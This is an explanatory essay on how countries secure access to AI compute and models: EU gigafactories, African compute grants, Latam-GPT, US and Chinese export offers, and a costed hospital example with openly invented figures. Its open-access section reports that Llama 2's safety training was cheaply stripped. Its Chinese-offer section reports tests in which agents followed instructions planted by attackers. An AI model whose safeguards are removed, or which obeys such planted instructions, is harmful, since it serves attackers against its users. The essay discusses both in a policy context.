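Most countries couldn't keep a large AI data centre busy by themselves, which is a good reason to share one. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large centres for training and running models. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), up to four projects could each get €500 million from the EU over two phases, and up to three larger ones €1 billion each. Member states will match the EU's money, bringing total public funding to €10 billion.

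Governments will put money into the EU's AI gigafactories by buying computing time. EuroHPC JU, which runs the EU's supercomputers, calls this public money an "anchor customer" and expects it to attract more than €20 billion from private investors (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

Each smaller site must eventually have at least three times as many advanced processors as Europe's leading AI centre has now, and each larger site at least four times as many. If that centre is JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000, seven sites would have at least 576,000 in total.

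None of this will help anyone soon. The deadline for the larger projects was 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved that for the smaller ones to February 2027 because some governments had not finished budgeting for them. The centres then have up to 18 months to begin operating, so the first will probably open in 2028.

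The gigafactories should make Europe much less dependent on foreign data centres, since they will be in Europe and public bodies will have paid for computing time on them. They won't do the same for chips, because the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware. Private investors will supply about two-thirds of the money. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who wrote before the final call, thought the plan looked more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional public resource. If he is right, a hospital's access to computing time in a shortage will depend on how well officials wrote the contract.

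African schemes are far smaller. In February 2026 a forum in Nairobi announced 1.5 million hours of chip time for 130 African innovators, according to *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) from UNDP, the UN's development agency. That equals about 171 chips running for a year, or 1.3 chips per recipient, which is enough to adapt an existing model or run a modest service but far too little to train a leading model. The Italian computing centre Cineca provides the hours, and Amazon and Microsoft add credits for their own clouds. When the credits run out, a start-up that has built its product on one of those clouds must start paying or move to another provider. UNDP and the African Development Bank are also designing an initiative that would raise up to $10 billion, partly for data infrastructure.

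Cassava Technologies, a private African company, is installing chips on the continent. It plans to have 12,000 Nvidia chips in five countries within three to four years, starting with 3,000 in South Africa, TechCentral reported. Its Cape Town site entered the June 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 36th place. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) says it is arranging for some of its grantees in eight African countries to use Cassava's computing power.

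Chatham House says one benefit of Africa's AI factory initiative is that it prices its services in local currencies. If a currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, a service priced in dollars becomes 25% more expensive in that currency. Local pricing protects a customer such as a clinic from that increase, at least until the operator has to buy more chips in dollars.

In Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*, the company's chief operating officer describes African businesses as "architects" of technology rather than just consumers. But the company will also offer customers Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, Gibson reported for the trade site IT-Online. A customer who chooses Claude through Cassava depends on Anthropic as much as before.

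### Building a national model

Governments usually want their own model because foreign ones have too little information about the country and its languages. Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates for the region, is being trained on court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian school textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. Public institutions can use it for free. CENIA's director suggested that hospitals might use it to manage logistics and medical resources.

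Latam-GPT cost only $550,000, and Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* reports that it has "no chance" of competing with the largest models on that budget. It was affordable because its developers adapted an existing model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, as Convergencia Latina (2026) explains. They did the first round of work on Amazon's cloud. Later versions should run on a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*.

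Latam-GPT therefore reduces dependence on foreign suppliers for data and skills. People in the region now know how to adapt a model, and they own a collection of documents they can reuse with a different one. The region still depends on foreign chips and on someone abroad to publish a good base model every year or two.

Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre built the Apertus model from scratch and released it in 2025, publishing the data and methods as well as the parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer, though even that machine uses Nvidia chips. Brookings takes Apertus as proof that a sovereign model is possible, but adds that Latin America would need the political will to keep investing.

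For most countries, adapting an open model is much better value than training one. A country that spends $50 million on training a model from scratch will probably get a weaker one than it could have downloaded, and will need to spend again when it goes out of date. The main exception is a country whose language no available model handles well, though a good collection of texts in that language may be enough to fix that.

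### Buying from several suppliers

A user with two AI suppliers can drop one, but to do so quickly it needs data in formats that any system can read, software that lets it plug in a different model, and a set of test cases with known answers. A hospital that already has 500 anonymised past cases, for example, can learn in a day or two whether a new model makes dangerous mistakes, without having to collect cases first.

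Cassava's exchange, CAIMEx, gives African developers access to several leading models through one platform, according to iAfrica. But the exchange is another supplier that can fail, so a careful customer also keeps direct accounts with the model providers.

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, also helps by letting customers leave a cloud provider on at most two months' notice. It normally gives them 30 days to move, during which the old service must continue, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for the switch. These rules deal well with suppliers that trap customers through fees and awkward formats, but are little use against a foreign government that orders a supplier to stop service immediately.

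A second supplier or a downloaded model protects a user from export controls only if the government that controls the first supplier cannot also restrict access to the alternative.

### Getting access in writing

A buyer can instead ask the supplier's government to promise access. On 23 November 2026, the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the department now uses instead of "AI".) Qatar must control physical and remote access to the chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

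This gives Qatar more certainty than most countries have. But "up to" sets a maximum and no minimum, and American companies will run two-thirds of the chips. The announcement doesn't mention a notice period or compensation if Washington changes its mind. A promise about exports also can't protect the buildings. In early 2026, Iranian drones attacked three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Convergencia Latina reports.

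A better guarantee would state how much notice the user gets before a cut-off, let the user keep running the version it has already tested until the notice period ends, and send disputes to a panel that neither side controls. A contract with a company can't provide this on its own, because an export order overrides it. A treaty could, but governments generally insist on an exception for national security, which is the reason they would give for a cut-off.

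The nuclear industry avoided part of this problem by storing fuel with a third party. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel a large power reactor. A country in good standing can buy from it if politics interrupts its normal supply. Donors paid about $150 million for the scheme.

One way to share AI without creating dependence might be to keep a sealed copy of a model on servers in a neutral country. If a government cut off foreign users without notice, the host would keep the service running for perhaps six months while those users found a replacement. Users would never receive the model's parameters, so they couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards. But the developer would have to agree, and its government could refuse to let the copy leave the country. The scheme would suit models used by hospitals and tax offices better than the strongest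 hacking models, which no government is likely to leave with a neutral host.

### Training people to test and switch

All of these options work better with local experts who can tell whether a model is good enough. These experts shorten the time needed to switch and help a ministry bargain by checking suppliers' claims. A national team of 30 evaluators earning $50,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year in salaries, a third of the price of the Tarapacá supercomputer.

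At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to build such skills in developing countries. Smaller programmes already exist. At the Nairobi forum, for example, the Italian centre Cyber 4.0 invited African AI start-ups to apply for hands-on training in cybersecurity.

The weakness of training is that graduates can leave. An AI company can pay an evaluator several times what a ministry pays, and a ministry that loses three of its five experts has little expertise left. A regional institute could offer better careers than any one small country, and it could rerun the joint tests that countries such as Kenya have so far helped write but not run. This is probably the cheapest remedy and the one governments have the least excuse to postpone.

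### The American offer

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. One of its stated goals, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. American-led groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33.

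American diplomats will now present these packages to foreign buyers as a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Salesforce, for example, is selling AI agents that run on its cloud and use both its own models and other companies' models.

The benefits listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026) go mainly to the sellers, who "may receive" diplomatic support, priority in export-control reviews and easier access to federal finance. The buyer gets a package that should work on arrival, which is an advantage for a country with few engineers, and may also get a cheaper loan. The department does not promise that the package will keep working if the buyer's relations with the United States deteriorate.

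In the same announcement, Michael Kratsios of the White House offered the world a "sovereign AI stack" and hoped to cement America's position as the "indispensable engine" of AI. These aims are hard to combine, because a country depends on any supplier it can't do without.

The June controls on Anthropic's models made the offer less attractive. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the controls showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers in Washington. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at a lobbying firm, thought the cut-off might be an isolated case, but expected companies to plan for losing a layer of their package. Washington could just as easily withdraw the "trusted partner" access that Lutnick proposed to the G7.

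A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for support for single deals without offering the whole stack. This is better for a buyer who wants to stay flexible, because it could buy American chips and run a model from anywhere. However, supporting one deal at a time makes the programme more likely to simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had already warned against this.

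### The Chinese offer

China mainly offers strong open-weight models that anyone can download, along with training and diplomacy. In 2024 it promised ten AI training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025, and the World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to continue this kind of work. According to Chatham House, many countries face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models.

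| Test | American full-stack package | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier cut the user off? | Yes, from hosted models and new chips | Not from a copy the user already has, but it can stop publishing new ones |
| How soon could the user switch? | Slowly, if one group supplies everything | Fairly quickly for the model, slowly for the chips |
| What is the main cost? | The package, and the work of leaving it | Chips, engineers and testing |
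| What still works after a cut-off? | Installed chips and any downloaded models | The downloaded model |

On these tests the Chinese models do better, although the chips they run on are often American. Users may also not know what they have downloaded. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A rival government ran those tests, and newer models may do better, but a hospital whose AI reads letters from outside should take the problem seriously. Chinese models can also give answers that follow the Communist Party's line, which matters more in a history lesson than in a pharmacy.

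A country can combine AI technology from several suppliers. For example, it can buy American chips, run a Chinese model on them and keep a European model in reserve. The United States could discourage this by granting trusted-partner status only to countries that avoid Chinese models. Using even a free Chinese model would then disqualify a country.

### What New Delhi committed anyone to

As host of the New Delhi summit, India wanted to make access to AI an international cause. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* summarises an article in which two Indian officials argued that wider access to computing power and data would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers".

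Ninety countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture endorsed the summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). In it, they "take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", which the declaration describes as voluntary and non-binding. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document doesn't mean agreeing with it. The Charter aims to promote access to basic AI resources, support local innovation and strengthen "resilient AI ecosystems". The declaration commits no money or chips to these aims and sets no dates for them.

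Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in a partisan Indian weekly, reports that 22 countries signed the Charter itself. It concedes that none of the summit's texts of this kind are binding, but calls them necessary precursors to binding agreements. This claim would be more plausible if the Charter came with something for later agreements to build on, such as a target for shared computing time.

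The summit also produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes. Companies voluntarily promised to study how people use AI in practice and to improve tests in different languages and settings. Better tests in Telugu or Kiswahili would make it easier to switch between suppliers, so the second promise may do more than the Charter to reduce dependence.

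India's domestic programme is much more concrete. It rents out more than 38,000 chips to Indian researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. If India opened a tenth of those chips to its neighbours, it would share over 20 times the Nairobi grant's computing time every year.

The World Economic Forum's work on AI sovereignty is also advisory. *Rethinking AI Sovereignty*, which it published with the consultancy Bain in January 2026, advises countries to combine investment in their own strengths with reliable partnerships. Kerry and his colleagues reached a similar position, which Kerry calls "managed interdependence". This is sensible, but it offers little to a country with no strengths that others need, because its partners would not depend on it in return.

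In *AI is only half the solution to economic growth* (World Economic Forum, 2026), law professor Richard Gold argues that governments that want their AI investments to bring sovereignty should also pay attention to open data and research. A new data centre doesn't help local firms much if a few large companies hold the patents and data those firms need.

### Open access against safety

Releasing a model's weights best protects users from a cut-off, but it also most worries safety researchers, because nobody can recall the weights and the safeguards are easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish stripped the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using a single chip. If testers discover six months after release that a model can help someone make a pathogen, a developer that hosts the model can block those requests the same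 day, whereas one that has released the weights can only publish a warning.

People who favour open models reply that restriction also harms people, because it leaves a few companies and two governments to decide who may use the best tools. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that the early review of Anthropic's Mythos model was at first open only to American participants, although other countries' networks had the same flaws. Open models also let outsiders look for faults that a company has missed or would rather not publish.

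Both sides are right about the facts, so the disagreement is about how much a particular release adds to the danger. Publishing a model adds little if criminals can already get an equally capable one, but it could add a great deal if the model is the first that can guide a novice through making a weapon. The US Commerce Department used this approach in 2024, when it found too little evidence to restrict open models and recommended watching for when the risk would change. Models have become much more capable since, particularly at hacking, so the 2024 finding is a poor guide to today's strongest ones.

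Part of the disagreement comes from the word "democratise". *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* (Seger, 2024) separates four meanings: letting more people use AI, develop it, profit from it, or govern it. These goals can conflict. A health ministry mostly wants to use AI, and a hosted model with a free allowance lets a clinic do that without giving anyone the parameters. Letting people develop AI requires more openness, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of this work, warns that publishing models is not always desirable just because it lets more people contribute.

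Three middle positions try to keep some of the benefits of both.

In a **staged release**, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and widens access as it learns more about the model. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. If a model is good at hacking, even a few months would give defenders time to repair the flaws it can find. The delay is only useful if the first group includes defenders in other countries, and it ends as soon as someone else publishes an equivalent model.

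**Leaving out dangerous knowledge.** Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data, leaving less for an attacker to recover. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats from a fairly small model's training data. The model kept its other abilities and resisted a long attempt to retrain it on the missing subject, but it could still use dangerous information if someone put it in a prompt. The method would be much harder to apply to hacking, because breaking software takes much the same knowledge as writing it.

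**Access could depend on shared evaluation.** Government institutes would test a model together before release. If the results fell below an agreed threshold, the developer could publish the parameters. Otherwise, the model would stay on servers run by several regional centres, so that no single government could cut everyone off. This option fits the evidence best, but some dangerous models would pass the tests, and each regional centre would be another place where somebody could steal the model.

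The conflict is smaller in practice, because most public services don't need a model near the threshold. A system that summarises medical records doesn't need to be able to break into networks. Governments could encourage the free spread of useful models while restricting the most dangerous ones, and few hospitals would be affected. However, the boundary between the two groups will keep changing, and some public services, such as cyber defence, do need the strongest models.

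### Equipping the hospitals

Suppose a middle-income country wants AI in its public hospitals to draft notes, translate for patients and flag urgent cases. Its health ministry is comparing a foreign hosted model, an open model on its own servers, and a service shared with four neighbouring countries. The ministry estimates a day without the system would cost $500,000 in extra staff time and delayed treatment.

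The hosted model costs $6 million a year. The ministry guesses that there is a 5% chance each year of a long cut-off, and that it would need 60 days to test and install a replacement. Its own servers would cost $10 million, mostly for chips and engineers. They would break down more often, but only for a few days. The regional service comes between the two on cost and reliability.

A fourth option is for the ministry to use the hosted model and keep a small downloaded one ready for urgent work, for an extra $1 million a year. After a cut-off, the hospitals would have no service for three days, then 57 days of partial service, each costing $100,000.

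| Option | Price per year | Interruption | Average loss per year | Total per year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted model | $6m | 5% chance, 60 days | $1.5m | $7.5m | $30m |
| Open model on own servers | $10m | 20% chance, 5 days | $0.5m | $10.5m | $2.5m |
| Regional shared service | $7m | 10% chance, 10 days | $0.5m | $7.5m | $5m |
| Hosted model with downloaded backup | $7m | 5% chance, 3 days without service and 57 on the backup | $0.4m | $7.4m | $7.2m |

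These numbers are invented, and the totals for three of the options are too close to choose between them. Those three differ much more in the last column. A ministry that could not absorb a $30 million loss should rule out the unprotected hosted model. Running everything on its own servers is the safest choice but costs about $3 million a year more than the others. It would become cheaper than the unprotected hosted model if a day's interruption cost more than $2 million.

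The hosted model sends patients' records abroad, which the law may forbid. The country could wait months for its own servers if it is one of the five that need American licences for advanced chips, such as Brazil or Indonesia. A regional service gives the country a vote, but a neighbour could still leave or refuse to pay, and few regions have a service that could take on a hospital system today.

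The ministry should probably start with the hosted model and keep a downloaded copy as a backup, then move to a regional service once one has run reliably for a year or two. Emergency departments should use the downloaded copy from the first day, so that the most urgent work never depends on a foreign connection. The ministry should also turn off the hosted model for one day each year, because a backup that nobody has practised using may take much longer than three days to start.
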